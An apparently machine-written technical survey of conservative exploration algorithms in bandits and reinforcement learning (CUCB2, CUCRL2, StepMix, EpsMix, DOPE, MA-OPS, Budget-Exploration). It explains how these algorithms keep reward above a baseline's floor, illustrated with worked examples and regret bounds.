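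CUCB2 makes two changes to Conservative UCB. One is to estimate past reward from the total received. Suppose four new pages have had 100 visitors each. If the confidence interval extends 2/√n either side of a page's observed click rate after n visitors, each page may have received up to 20 more clicks than expected through luck, so Conservative UCB subtracts 80 clicks in total. But all four pages are very unlikely to have been that lucky at once. A comparable allowance for the total over 400 visitors is 2√400 = 40 clicks. This allowance remains valid even though the learner chooses each page after seeing earlier results, because the luck in each round still averages zero.

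The other change concerns what to do when the optimistic candidate fails the check. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and the floor is 0.45 per visitor, so the next page needs a lower bound of at least 0.35. The options are:

| Page | Lower bound | Upper bound | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.90 | no |
| B | 0.40 | 0.70 | yes |
| C | 0.51 | 0.56 | yes |
| Old page | 0.50 | 0.50 | yes |

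Conservative UCB considers only page A, rejects it and shows the old page. Wu and colleagues had suggested playing the action with the highest lower bound in such cases, which here is page C. Page C is safe and better than the old page, but there is little left to learn about it. CUCB2 shows page B, the most promising of the pages that pass.

Garcelon and colleagues compared the algorithms on 70 random problems with ten actions, a million rounds and α = 0.05, and reported the problem on which CUCB2 had the smallest advantage. Even on that problem, the new estimate alone reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule alone by 12%, and both together by more than 51%. With 30 actions described by 100 features, the linear version reduced regret by 38%, almost entirely through the choice rule. On the joke ratings, the linear version had less than half the regret of Conservative Linear UCB. The proven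 regret bound has the same order as before, so the evidence that CUCB2 is better comes mainly from these simulations.

### When nobody knows the baseline's value

If the old page's click rate is uncertain, the algorithm also needs an interval for μ0. Wu and colleagues first combine everything that depends on μ0. Suppose T0 of the first t visitors saw the old page. Those visitors brought in T0μ0 and the floor requires (1 − α)tμ0, so the baseline's contribution to the budget is

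(T0 − (1 − α)t)μ0.

If T0 is at least (1 − α)t, the budget is never negative, and the floor holds whatever μ0 is. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the highest plausible value of μ0, which gives the smallest budget consistent with the data. The regret bound barely changes, with the 6 in its last term becoming a 7. Knowing μ0 also made relatively little difference in the simulations.

The linear case leaves more room for improvement. Kazerouni and colleagues bound the learner's reward and the baseline's separately, while Cheng bounds the difference between them. In simulations with 20 past observations of varied actions and 200 new rounds, the learner used the baseline in 88.2% of rounds with separate bounds and in 19.4% with a bound on the difference.

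That version still calculated each round's bound only once. Recalculating the bound on all past rounds together with the latest data, and keeping the old bound when it was better, reduced fallback to 0.5% of rounds. The learner then earned 6.06% more than the baseline, compared with 6.13% for a learner with no floor. When all 20 past observations came from the baseline, bounding the difference hardly helped, with fallback in 91.8% of rounds, but recalculating reduced this to 12.1%. None of Cheng's protected learners broke the floor. The simulations used rewards that were actually linear and a known noise level, so they don't show how the method performs when these assumptions fail.

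### Rewards that an adversary chooses

All of these methods assume that an action's expected reward follows a fixed rule. Wu and colleagues also consider an adversary who can let a page do well for a week and then make it earn nothing. Past clicks can't support a lower bound then, so their algorithm uses the worst-case test that Du and colleagues' algorithm uses for realised rewards. It follows a standard algorithm for adversarial bandits when the test allows and plays the baseline otherwise.

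This raises the penalty for the floor from order KL/(αμ0) to order KL²/(αμ0)². With four new pages and αμ0 = 0.05, the penalty goes from 80 to 1,600, leaving out L and constants. It grows because the loss of an adversarial algorithm may grow like √(Kt), which the allowance αμ0t does not match until t reaches K/(αμ0)². Wu and colleagues left open whether a better algorithm could avoid the increase.

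Later work obtained stronger guarantees by assuming more about the baseline. Hu and colleagues report that Müller and colleagues (2025) kept the expected loss relative to the baseline constant while regret against an adversary grew at close to the usual square-root rate. Their method requires that the number of rounds be known in advance and that the baseline give every action a positive probability, which excludes a company whose baseline is to always show the same old page.

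### Neural networks and preferences

Neural networks can represent rewards that no weighted sum of features fits, but it is hard to get a reliable confidence set for a network's predictions. In *Conservative Contextual Bandits*, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2025) avoid the need for one. They work with costs and require the total expected cost to stay below (1 + α) times the baseline's.

Their algorithm C-SquareCB explores by inverse gap weighting. It plays each action other than the one with the lowest predicted cost with probability

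1/(K + γ × gap),

where K is now the number of all actions, the gap is the difference in predicted cost and γ controls how much it explores. The action with the lowest predicted cost gets the remaining probability. With three actions, predicted costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and γ = 50, the probabilities are about 83%, 12.5% and 4%.

For the safety check, the algorithm adds up the predicted costs of its exploratory rounds and the known costs of its baseline rounds, and then adds an allowance for prediction errors:

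16√(m(Reg + ln(4/δ))).

Here m is the number of exploratory rounds, and Reg is an upper bound on how much the network's total squared error exceeds that of the best function it could have learned. The allowance is very cautious. Even with Reg = 1, the lowest value the theory permits, and δ = 0.05, it is about 370 after 100 exploratory rounds, although the total cost of those rounds cannot exceed 100. Using the observed costs would also guarantee safety, but Deb and colleagues could not then bound how often the algorithm falls back on the baseline. For the version that uses a neural network, they prove a regret bound of order √(KT log T) + K log T/α over T rounds.

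C-SquareCB and a related algorithm, C-FastCB, had lower regret than Conservative Linear UCB on all six classification datasets used to test them. The tests treated each class as an action, with a loss of 0.01 for the right class and 1 for any other. The baseline always chose the same class, which is a much weaker policy than most companies would have in use, so these results are little evidence of how the algorithms would perform with a strong baseline.

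In *Conservative Dueling Bandits*, the learner sees only which of two items a user prefers. It cannot tell from these comparisons how good any item is in absolute terms, because the user's choices would stay the same if every item became equally more useful. The paper proves that Conservative Linear UCB's safety check can therefore fail to approve good actions however much data the algorithm collects, and regret then grows in proportion to time.

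The paper instead scores an item by its probability of beating the best item available, and sets a floor on the total score of the better item in each pair. Showing the baseline next to itself provides no information, so the algorithm falls back by pairing the baseline with whichever promising item it would learn most from. Because only the better item counts, any pair that includes the baseline is safe under this floor, though a user may still see one poor item. The algorithm also requires the baseline's score, or at least limits on it, which is hard to determine before the best item is known.

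In simulations with α = 0.05, the average score of a learner without a performance floor fell to 84% of the baseline's and stayed below the required 95% for about 100 rounds. The protected learner never fell below 99%, but its regret was 1.39 times the unprotected learner's. Both learners used confidence intervals much narrower than the theory requires, so the safety guarantee does not cover these runs. The protected learner's intervals were a twentieth of the proven width.

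### Floors without a budget to rebuild

A learner can save up a budget for exploration only if past rewards count toward the floor and the baseline is still available. Past rewards do not count when the floor applies to each round separately. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* applies such a per-round floor to a network of agents that take a common action but value it differently. The floor applies to the average across the agents, so an action can meet it even if some agents do much worse than before.

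*SHPRR* (2026) considers a learner that cannot play the baseline, such as a company that has already taken its old page offline. The learner tries to find the best new action while keeping its total reward at most a fixed amount B below what the baseline would have earned on average. If B = 10 and the old page's click rate was 0.5, the learner would use up all of B if none of its first 20 visitors clicked. It can earn some of that back, but only from the new pages.

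## Exploring when actions change later situations

In a Markov decision process, following the baseline policy may not rebuild the exploration budget, because an earlier action can leave the system in a state where even the baseline performs badly.

Suppose a pump earns 10 a day under a baseline that includes regular maintenance. The tolerated loss is 10%, so the cumulative floor rises by 9 a day. The learner runs the baseline for ten days and then tries a policy that skips maintenance, which earns 11 a day but wears out the pump. When the learner goes back to the baseline, the worn pump earns only 7 a day until a repair ten days later.

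| Days | Policy | State of the pump | Reward per day | Budget at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | baseline | good | 10 | 10 |
| 11–15 | no maintenance | wearing out | 11 | 20 |
| 16–25 | baseline | worn | 7 | 0 |
| 26–30 | baseline | repaired | 10 | 5 |

The new policy doubles the budget in five days, but the loss comes after the learner has returned to the baseline. On day 15 the learner appears to have 20 units to spare, but using even 5 of them on another experiment would take the total below the floor before the repair, even if the learner ran the baseline from then on. A safety test therefore has to account for the state in which a policy leaves the system as well as what the policy earns.

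### Testing a policy against the worst plausible model

CUCRL2, the algorithm that Garcelon and colleagues proposed in 2020, does this for a process that never resets. It extends UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm for decision processes. CUCRL2 divides time into stretches and runs a single policy during each. At the start of a stretch it takes these steps:

1. Use all the data so far, including data from the baseline, to compute confidence intervals for the mean reward of every action in every state and for the probabilities of the next states. Together, the intervals define a set of plausible models of the environment.
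2. Find the optimistic policy, which is the one with the highest gain (average reward per step in the long run) under any plausible model.
3. Find the lowest gain that any plausible model gives this same policy.
4. Use that lowest gain to test whether running the policy could break the cumulative floor.
5. If the policy passes, run it. Otherwise run the baseline.

The test also needs to know how much a bad starting state can cost. The span of a policy, s, is the most that the starting state can change its total reward in the long run. If the pump starts worn, the baseline loses 3 a day for ten days, so its span s0 is 30. A policy with gain g that runs for T steps earns at least gT − s on average, whatever state it starts in. The learner can therefore be sure of the floor if

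Σ (gⱼTⱼ − sⱼ) ≥ (1 − α)(g0t + s0).

The sum runs over all stretches, including the one about to start. Tⱼ is the length of stretch j, t is the total number of steps, and gⱼ and sⱼ are the gain and span of that stretch's policy under the pessimistic evaluation. The baseline's gain g0 and span s0 are assumed known. The left side is the least the policies could have earned on average, and the right side is the most the floor could require.

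UCRL2 ends a stretch once it has doubled its data on some action in some state, so nobody knows in advance how long the next stretch will last. CUCRL2 also prevents a stretch from being more than one step longer than the previous one. If the new policy might earn less than the floor, the test assumes the policy will run for this maximum length.

The test is very cautious because it deducts a span for every stretch, even when the baseline continues from one stretch into the next. In the pump example, a baseline stretch of T days adds T to the budget, but the test counts only T − 30. If the stretches last 1 day, then 2, then 3 and so on, which is as long as the rule allows, the learner has to run the baseline for 60 stretches, or 1,830 days, before the test shows any budget. By then the true budget is 1,830, as much as the baseline earns in half a year.

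### When the learner can't get back

Garcelon and colleagues prove that with high probability CUCRL2 keeps the floor at every step. With S states and A actions, its regret after T steps is, leaving out constants and logarithms, of order

DS√(AT) + (g* − g0) × [(D + Υ)√(SAT)/(αg0) + (D + Υ)²S²A/(αg0)²],

where g* is the gain of the best policy. D is the average number of steps that it takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states that are hardest to connect, if the learner chooses the quickest policy. Υ is the same number for the slowest policy.

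The part before the plus sign is the regret of UCRL2 without a floor, and the rest is the loss from running the baseline. Both grow like √T, so a run 100 times as long has about a tenth of the average loss per step. Under CUCRL2, the number of steps spent on the baseline can also grow like √T. One reason is that the length of stretches is limited, so T steps contain at least about √(2T) stretches, and the baseline has to earn enough to cover a deduction for each.

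CUCRL2's guarantee requires that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, whereas UCRL2 requires only that some policy does. If one available policy never repairs a broken pump, Υ is infinite and the regret bound is useless. CUCRL2 needs the stronger condition because it must compute a lower bound on the reward its past policies earned, and no useful bound exists for a policy that can get stuck in a bad state. The theory therefore allows for slow recovery but doesn't cover systems that a policy can damage permanently. Garcelon and colleagues (2020) left open whether this assumption and the dependence on Υ are unavoidable.

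The problem mostly disappears when each episode begins in a fresh starting state, because damage from one episode doesn't carry over to the next and the baseline immediately earns V0 again. For this case, Garcelon and colleagues describe a simpler algorithm that adds up a lower confidence bound on the value of each exploratory policy and the known value of each baseline episode. The number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with time.

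### CUCRL2 in simulations

The main experiment was a stock-control problem. Each month a manager decides how many items to order for a store that holds at most six, and demand is random. The best policy has a gain of 0.603, and the baseline has a gain of 0.565. In 100 simulated runs of 70,000 steps each, CUCRL2 followed the baseline at first, and did so for longer when α was smaller. It then alternated between the baseline and optimistic policies, and finally behaved like UCRL2. CUCRL2 never fell below the performance floor, while UCRL2 did in a significant share of the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

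This problem hardly tests recovery from bad states. The baseline's span is 0.651, so even the worst starting stock reduces its total reward by little more than one month's worth. With a 10% tolerance, the calculation that gave 1,830 days for the pump gives only 276 steps here.

A harder test, with 121 states and four actions, was to maintain a machine with several components that share a load. The baseline was a nearly optimal rule for replacing worn components, except that it chose a random action 30% of the time. Its gain was 0.82, against 0.89 for the best policy, and α was only 0.001. UCRL2 was below the floor 53% of the time during the first 140,000 steps and caused several complete system failures. CUCRL2 learned more slowly but never fell below the floor. In another test, on a small grid with a pit where every episode started from the same square, an ordinary optimistic learner violated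 a 5% tolerance in 83% of the first 300 episodes.

In the stock-control runs, Garcelon and colleagues re-evaluated all past policies with the latest data at every stretch. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but their proof of the regret bound does not cover the re-evaluation. The method must also build a model of every state and action, which is impractical for large problems. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) examines whether a learner can meet the performance floor without such a model, by estimating a policy's value from data that other policies collected.

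### A floor in every episode

If the floor applies to each episode separately, the learner cannot use gains from earlier episodes to offset later losses. In each episode, its policy's value can fall below the baseline's by at most κ, the margin between the baseline's value and the floor. StepMix, an algorithm by Li and colleagues, uses this margin by mixing the baseline with an optimistic policy. It assumes that the baseline's value is above the floor.

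At the start of each episode, StepMix computes an optimistic policy from the data collected so far. It then forms H + 1 candidate policies, where H is the number of steps in an episode. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy for the rest. StepMix calculates a lower confidence bound on each candidate's value.

Here is an example with three steps, a reward of at most 1 per step and a floor of 2.2:

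| Candidate | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Lower bound on value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | baseline | baseline | baseline | 2.6 |
| 2 | baseline | baseline | optimistic | 2.5 |
| 1 | baseline | optimistic | optimistic | 1.9 |
| 0 | optimistic | optimistic | optimistic | 1.4 |

Following the baseline early in an episode and exploring later limits the loss, because a bad action can reduce the reward at that step and every later one.

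StepMix looks for the candidate that passes the floor with the fewest baseline steps, which here is candidate 2. It mixes this with its riskier neighbour, candidate 1. If L₂ and L₁ are their lower bounds, the weight on candidate 1 is

ρ = (L₂ − floor)/(L₂ − L₁) = (2.5 − 2.2)/(2.5 − 1.9) = 0.5.

The two candidates differ only in step 2. The learner therefore follows the baseline in step 1, chooses between the baseline and the optimistic policy with equal probability in step 2, and follows the optimistic policy in step 3. The lower bound for this mixture is 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1.9 = 2.2, which equals the floor.

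As data come in, the lower bounds rise and the mixture moves toward the optimistic policy. If L₁ rises to 2.1, the weight on candidate 1 becomes 0.75. Once L₁ reaches 2.2, StepMix starts mixing candidate 1 with candidate 0, and when candidate 0 passes on its own, StepMix runs the optimistic policy throughout. At the beginning, there are too few data for any candidate to pass, even candidate 3, which is the baseline. StepMix runs the baseline anyway because it is assumed to be safe.

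The method depends on mixing neighbours, which are policies that differ in only one step. Suppose a robot gets round a pillar if it steps left twice or right twice, and earns 1 for getting round and 0 for hitting the pillar. "Always left" and "always right" both have a value of 1. But if the robot chooses between them at random in each step, it goes left once and right once in half of its attempts and hits the pillar, so its value is 0.5. Mixing two safe policies step by step can therefore give an unsafe one. If the policies are neighbours, the robot makes only one random choice, so every episode follows one of the two policies from start to finish, and the value of the mixture is the weighted average of their values.

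### Does a coin toss count as safe?

EpsMix, the other algorithm that Li and colleagues propose, chooses randomly between the baseline and the optimistic policy once before each episode, then runs that policy for the whole episode. With the lower bounds in the table, the probability of choosing the optimistic policy is (2.6 − 2.2)/(2.6 − 1.4), or a third. The average lower bound is again 2.2, but in a third of episodes the learner runs a policy whose value may be as low as 1.4.

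Li and colleagues say that EpsMix is less conservative than StepMix for this reason. The difference is smaller than their description suggests, because StepMix also tosses a coin. In the example, it does so in step 2, but tossing the coin before the episode would give the same probabilities for everything that follows. StepMix therefore in effect runs candidate 1, whose value may be as low as 1.9, in half of its episodes. So both algorithms can run a policy below the floor. In this example, the possible shortfall is 0.3 in half of the episodes under StepMix and 0.8 in a third of them under EpsMix.

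Researchers commonly count a random mixture of a baseline and an exploratory policy as safe if the mixture meets the limit on average. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) describes an earlier algorithm, S-OPS, which chooses randomly between the two policies at the start of each episode. The paper applies the limit to the average over that choice. This is reasonable for a company with many similar episodes, such as days of trading, because the results of the random choices soon average out.

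EpsMix is harder to defend if each episode is the treatment of a different patient. Before the toss, a doctor can truthfully tell the patient that the expected benefit meets the floor, much as in a randomised trial. After the toss, the doctor may know that the patient is about to get a treatment that nobody has shown to meet the floor. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the patient agreed to. EpsMix would break a rule that nobody may start a treatment without evidence that it meets the floor.

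A stricter learner could run only candidates that pass on their own, which in the example means candidate 2 with no mixing. But it would follow the baseline in step 2 of every episode. Without the coin toss, the learner gets no data on the optimistic policy's action in that step if the baseline never takes it, and the lower bound for candidate 1 may never rise enough to pass.

### How well StepMix and EpsMix work

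Li and colleagues prove that both algorithms eventually run the optimistic policy in nearly all episodes. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of other episodes is at most of order H³SA(1/κ² + S/κ), so halving a small κ roughly quadruples this limit. With constants included, the limit is far too large to use for planning, because the constant in front of 1/κ² is about 9 × 10¹⁴.

The experiments used a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and three steps per episode. The baseline chose good actions more often than bad ones, by a margin that varied across the experiments. Over ten runs in each setting, StepMix and EpsMix both reached the best policy without falling below the performance floor, and EpsMix was slightly faster. An optimistic algorithm without the floor constraint also reached the best policy but fell below the floor in early episodes. A higher floor slowed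 learning, and a better baseline sped it up.

These results are encouraging, but the problem is very small. It has only 75 combinations of state, action and step, so a learner can collect plenty of data on each. Its rewards and transitions are also random, so it probably contains few of the traps that make decision processes difficult.

### OptPess-LP and DOPE

OptPess-LP and DOPE are algorithms for constrained decision processes, so they can also keep a reward floor if it is written as a cost limit. Both start from a known safe baseline. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed OptPess-LP in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*. It raises its estimates of both reward and cost where data are scarce, so a policy that explores gets a higher estimated reward but also a higher estimated cost. The algorithm runs the policy with the highest raised reward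 among those whose raised cost is within the limit. It leaves the baseline only once the baseline's raised cost is below the midpoint between its true cost and the limit.

Liu and colleagues prove that with high probability OptPess-LP never exceeds the limit and that its regret grows like √K over K episodes. They reported no experiments, but when Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) implemented the algorithm, they found that it ran the baseline for very long periods.

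A calculation shows why. OptPess-LP adds (1 + HS)√(Z/n) to the estimated cost of a step, where n is the number of earlier visits to that state and action at that step, and Z is a logarithmic term. Take a problem with four states, two actions and three steps, a baseline whose cost is 0.3 below the limit, and a 5% chance of failure. The three additions together must be less than 0.15, and Z is about 25, so

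3 × 13 × √(25/n) < 0.15.

This requires n to be about 1.7 million. The algorithm would have to run the baseline for at least that many episodes, even if all its estimates were exact.

Bura and colleagues designed DOPE to explore sooner. It also raises the cost of unfamiliar actions, but it evaluates each policy under the most favourable plausible model instead of the best estimate. They prove that the raised costs offset this optimism, so the policies are still safe. In one of their simulations, a phone streamed media from a base station that offered a fast and a slow service. The aim was to avoid an empty buffer while using the fast service in at most half of the steps. DOPE and OptPess-LP both kept within the limit, but DOPE soon moved away from its baseline, while OptPess-LP kept losing reward at the same rate. Starting DOPE from a less cautious baseline reduced its regret slightly.

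Li and colleagues compared all four algorithms on another random problem, with four states, two actions and three steps. None broke the floor, and all began by running the baseline. DOPE left the baseline first, followed by StepMix and EpsMix, while OptPess-LP never left it. DOPE still had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, so leaving the baseline early did not mean learning efficiently.

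A likely reason is that DOPE's exploration bonus is inversely proportional to the margin between the baseline's cost and the limit. When the margin is small, the bonus can outweigh real differences in reward for a long time. StepMix chooses its optimistic policy without regard to the margin and uses the margin only to decide how much of that policy to run. This works because StepMix's constraint is on the reward itself, so a policy with higher reward is also further above the floor. DOPE's limit is on a separate cost, which need not fall as reward rises, so its task is harder in general.

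All of these algorithms keep separate counts for every state. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, extended the per-episode guarantee to problems in which rewards, costs and transitions depend linearly on a set of known features. Their algorithm runs the safe baseline only while its estimates are too uncertain to confirm that the baseline is safe. They prove that the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically. After that, policies close to the baseline are also provably safe, and the learner can move away from the baseline step by step. The computing time does not depend on the number of states. An earlier method for such problems needed time of order Kᴴ for K episodes of H steps, or 10³⁰ operations for 1,000 episodes of ten steps, and it did not guarantee safety in every episode.

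### Learning the baseline from past data

An organisation may have records of how its system behaved but no written policy to give an algorithm. A hospital, for example, may have thousands of treatment records without knowing exactly how its doctors chose the treatments. Li and colleagues show that a learner can extract a baseline from such records and pass it to StepMix or EpsMix.

VI-LCB comes from earlier work on learning from fixed datasets. It works backwards from the last step of an episode. For each state and action, it estimates the total reward from that step to the end and subtracts a penalty proportional to H/√n, where H is the number of steps in an episode and n is the number of relevant records. It then chooses the action with the highest result. An action that looks good only because of a few lucky records gets a large penalty, so the learned policy stays close to what the records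 support.

The past policy's value has to be above the floor. With enough records, the learned baseline's value is then at least halfway between the floor and the past policy's value, with high probability. If the doctors' value was 2.6 and the floor is 2.2, the learned baseline has a value of at least 2.4. StepMix then has a guaranteed margin of 0.2 instead of 0.4, which roughly quadruples the part of its regret bound that depends on 1/κ².

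The number of records needed is of order H⁵SA/(V − floor)², where V is the value of the past policy, so a past policy only just above the floor requires a lot of data. In their experiment on the problem with five states and five actions, Li and colleagues used 5,000 records from one past policy and 8,000 from a better one, with a floor of 2.2. No policy in that problem can have a value above 3, so V − floor is at most 0.8, and the formula gives at least about 9,500 records before its constant and logarithmic factors are included. The guarantee therefore did not cover these runs, but both algorithms still learned about as well as they did with a given baseline.

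Li and colleagues also report that more records gave a better starting point and faster learning. But the larger dataset came from the better policy, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the number of records.

### Looking for a safer baseline

If a small margin slows learning so much, it may help to look for a baseline with a larger margin before trying to improve anything else. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm, MA-OPS, does this for limits on separate costs. Their setting is also demanding because the rewards can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, although the costs follow a fixed distribution.

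Suppose a machine may suffer an expected 10 units of wear per episode. The baseline causes at most 9.5, and an exploratory policy might cause 14.5. To stay within the limit on average, S-OPS has to choose the baseline with probability

(14.5 − 10)/(14.5 − 9.5) = 0.9,

so it explores in only 10% of episodes. With a baseline that causes 6 units of wear, the probability falls to 4.5/8.5, or 53%, and the learner can explore in 47% of episodes.

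MA-OPS first searches for such a baseline, mixing in the original one to stay within the limit in every episode. It stops searching once it has a policy whose margin is at least ρ/2, where ρ is the largest margin any policy can achieve. Up to logarithmic factors, the search takes on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes, where d is the original baseline's margin. MA-OPS then runs S-OPS with the new baseline. Zuo and Stradi prove that no safe algorithm can improve on how MA-OPS's regret depends on d, ρ and the number of episodes, except by logarithmic factors.

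The new baseline may earn less reward than the old one because the search considers only cost. That doesn't matter much, since the baseline is there to make exploration safe. But when the limit is a reward floor, a larger margin means a higher value, so searching for a safer baseline is the same as searching for a better policy.

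## Estimating what the floor costs in learning speed

The smaller the margin, the longer a learner has to run its baseline before it can explore freely. Before starting, a company can estimate how long that will take with a method by Yang and colleagues. The method calculates how far an ordinary exploration algorithm that ignores the floor could fall below it. The baseline then has to build up a budget of that size.

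### The largest shortfall

For many ordinary algorithms, regret after t rounds is at most about C√t, where C is larger for harder problems. Ignoring constants and logarithms, C is about √A in a bandit problem with A new actions, so four new pages give C = 2.

Suppose Zonlex lets such an algorithm choose pages for t visitors. The best page would earn (μ0 + Δ0)t clicks, so the algorithm earns at least (μ0 + Δ0)t − C√t. The floor requires (μ0 − κ)t. The shortfall is therefore at most

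C√t − (κ + Δ0)t.

The second term is an allowance: in each round, the algorithm can lose κ + Δ0 compared with the best page and still be at the floor. With κ = 0.05 and Δ0 = 0.1, the numbers are:

| Visitors so far | Regret, 2√t | Allowance, 0.15t | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 44 | 13.3 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| 178 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 0 |
| 400 | 40.0 | 60.0 | none |

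The shortfall is a quadratic function of √t. It peaks when √t = C/(2(κ + Δ0)), and its value there is

C²/(4(κ + Δ0)),

which is 6.7 clicks after 44 visitors. A simple case gives the same figure. If the best new page has a click rate of 0.6 and the other three have 0.2, an algorithm that shows all four equally often earns 0.3 clicks per visitor. That is 0.15 below the floor, or 6.7 clicks over 44 visitors.

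After 178 visitors, the algorithm is back at the floor, so a floor that applied only at the end of a longer run would require no baseline rounds.

### From shortfall to baseline rounds

Each baseline round adds κ to the budget, so covering the shortfall takes

C²/(4κ(κ + Δ0))

rounds, here about 133. Each of them loses Δ0 compared with the best page, so the floor adds about 13 clicks to the regret. This added regret is the price of the floor.

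If Zonlex halves κ to 0.025, the shortfall rises only to 8 clicks, but each baseline round adds half as much to the budget. The company therefore needs 320 baseline rounds and forgoes 32 clicks by running them.

| Tolerated loss α | Margin κ | Largest shortfall | Baseline rounds | Price in clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 5.0 | 50 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6.7 | 133 | 13 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 8.0 | 320 | 32 |
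| 1% | 0.005 | 9.5 | 1,905 | 190 |
| 0.2% | 0.001 | 9.9 | 9,901 | 990 |

Yang and colleagues turn this calculation into an algorithm called Budget-Exploration. It runs the baseline for the calculated number of rounds, then switches to the ordinary algorithm and never checks the budget again. Their version leaves out the 4 in the formula, so it saves four times as much.

Wu and colleagues describe BudgetFirst, which saves enough clicks to cover the regret of the whole run. With C = 2 and 10,000 visitors, it must save 200 clicks, which takes 4,000 baseline rounds. With a million visitors it needs 40,000 baseline rounds, while Budget-Exploration needs no more than it did with 10,000 visitors. BudgetFirst saves too much because it does not count the allowance, which exceeds the regret after 178 visitors.

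Budget-Exploration requires Δ0 as an input, and a company that guesses too high can fall below the floor. If Zonlex assumed that the best new page was 0.4 better than the old one, it would run only 44 baseline rounds and build up a budget of 2.2 clicks, although it might need 6.7. Assuming Δ0 = 0 is safe but raises the number of baseline rounds to 400.

LCBCE, short for Lower Confidence Bound for Conservative Exploration, avoids the guess. In each round it takes these steps:

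1. The ordinary algorithm proposes a policy. It also supplies lower confidence bounds on the values of this policy and of every exploratory policy so far.
2. LCBCE adds up the amounts by which these bounds fall short of the floor, counting any excess as negative.
3. If the total is no more than κ times the number of baseline rounds so far, it runs the proposed policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

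Conservative UCB applies the same kind of test to bandits. Its budget has to cover the uncertainty in the lower bounds as well as the regret. If that uncertainty also grows like C√t, then 2C replaces C in the formula, and the 133 baseline rounds become 533. Not knowing Δ0 therefore multiplies the number of baseline rounds by a factor that does not depend on the length of the run.

### Why a better algorithm can't avoid the price

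The same quadratic gives a regret lower bound. Take any algorithm that keeps the floor, and delete the baseline rounds from its run. What remains is an ordinary exploration algorithm. For each such algorithm there is some problem on which its regret is at least of order C√t, so on that problem its shortfall reaches the order of C²/(κ + Δ0). The deleted baseline rounds must have covered this shortfall, at a loss of Δ0 each. The total regret over T rounds is therefore at least of the order of the larger of

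C√T and C²Δ0/(κ(κ + Δ0)).

The run has to be long enough for the shortfall to reach its peak. With C = 2 and Zonlex's numbers, the proof requires about 578 rounds.

Wu and colleagues had already proved a lower bound for bandits. With K new actions and n rounds, it is the larger of K/(51.5κ) and √(Kn/51.5). Although the bound doesn't contain Δ0, it doesn't show that a company with a nearly optimal baseline must lose this much, because Wu and colleagues could choose the problem used in the proof. When κ is small enough for the first term to matter, they chose one in which Δ0/(κ + Δ0) is more than 0.9. Yang and colleagues point out that the two bounds then agree up to a constant.

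Zonlex's ratio is 0.67, so its problem is not of this kind. With four new pages and 10,000 visitors, the first term is larger only if κ is below 0.0028, which corresponds to a tolerated loss of about 0.6%.

The deletion argument depends on baseline rounds teaching the learner nothing about the alternatives, as when the baseline is an old web page unrelated to the new ones. In a decision process, however, running the baseline shows the learner which states follow which. Yang and colleagues exclude this by treating the baseline as an option that gives a reward of V0 and ends the episode immediately, so the floor could slow learning by less than their bound. A baseline that tries each action some of the time can also teach the learner about all of them, which is why Hu and colleagues warn against applying such general results without checking their assumptions.

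### Rates for bandits and decision processes

In each of the four cases below, the ordinary regret is of order C√T and the floor adds regret of order C²Δ0/(κ(κ + Δ0)), so only C² changes from case to case. T counts rounds for bandits and episodes for decision processes. A tabular process has S states, A actions and H steps per episode, and the learner keeps separate estimates for every state. In a low-rank process, rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features.

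| Problem | C² in the lower bound | C² in the upper bound | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A actions | A | A | yes |
| Linear bandit with d features | d² | d² | yes |
| Tabular decision process | H³SA | H³SA | yes |
| Low-rank decision process | d²H³ | d³H⁴ | no, they differ by a factor of dH |

These rates leave out logarithms. Some other upper bounds have κ² in place of κ(κ + Δ0), including Garcelon and colleagues' bound for linear bandits and StepMix's bound under its stricter per-episode floor. With Zonlex's numbers, using κ² makes the estimated slowdown from the floor three times as large.

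The match for tabular processes depends on a later result. Yang and colleagues used UCBVI, an algorithm whose regret bound is of order √(H³SAT) + H³S²A. The second term doesn't grow with T, so it hardly matters in a long run without a floor, but it matters with one because the largest shortfall occurs early. With ten states, four actions, five steps, κ = 0.25 and Δ0 = 0.5, the first term alone leads to about 6,700 baseline episodes, and the two together to about 200,000.

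*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) removed the start-up term by proving that a modified version of another algorithm has regret of order √(H³SAT) from the first episode on. The bound also contains the fifth power of a logarithm under the square root. For 100,000 episodes of this example and a 5% chance of failure, that factor is about 3 million, and it multiplies C². The theorem therefore establishes how the slowdown in learning grows, but the bound is too large to use for planning an experiment.

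Recent regret bounds for ordinary exploration still include large start-up terms. For processes whose rules are the same at every step, *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026) proves a regret rate of √(SAT) that does not depend on episode length, plus a term of order S⁸A³. With ten states (S) and four actions (A), S⁸A³ is 6.4 billion. The paper leaves open whether this term is necessary.

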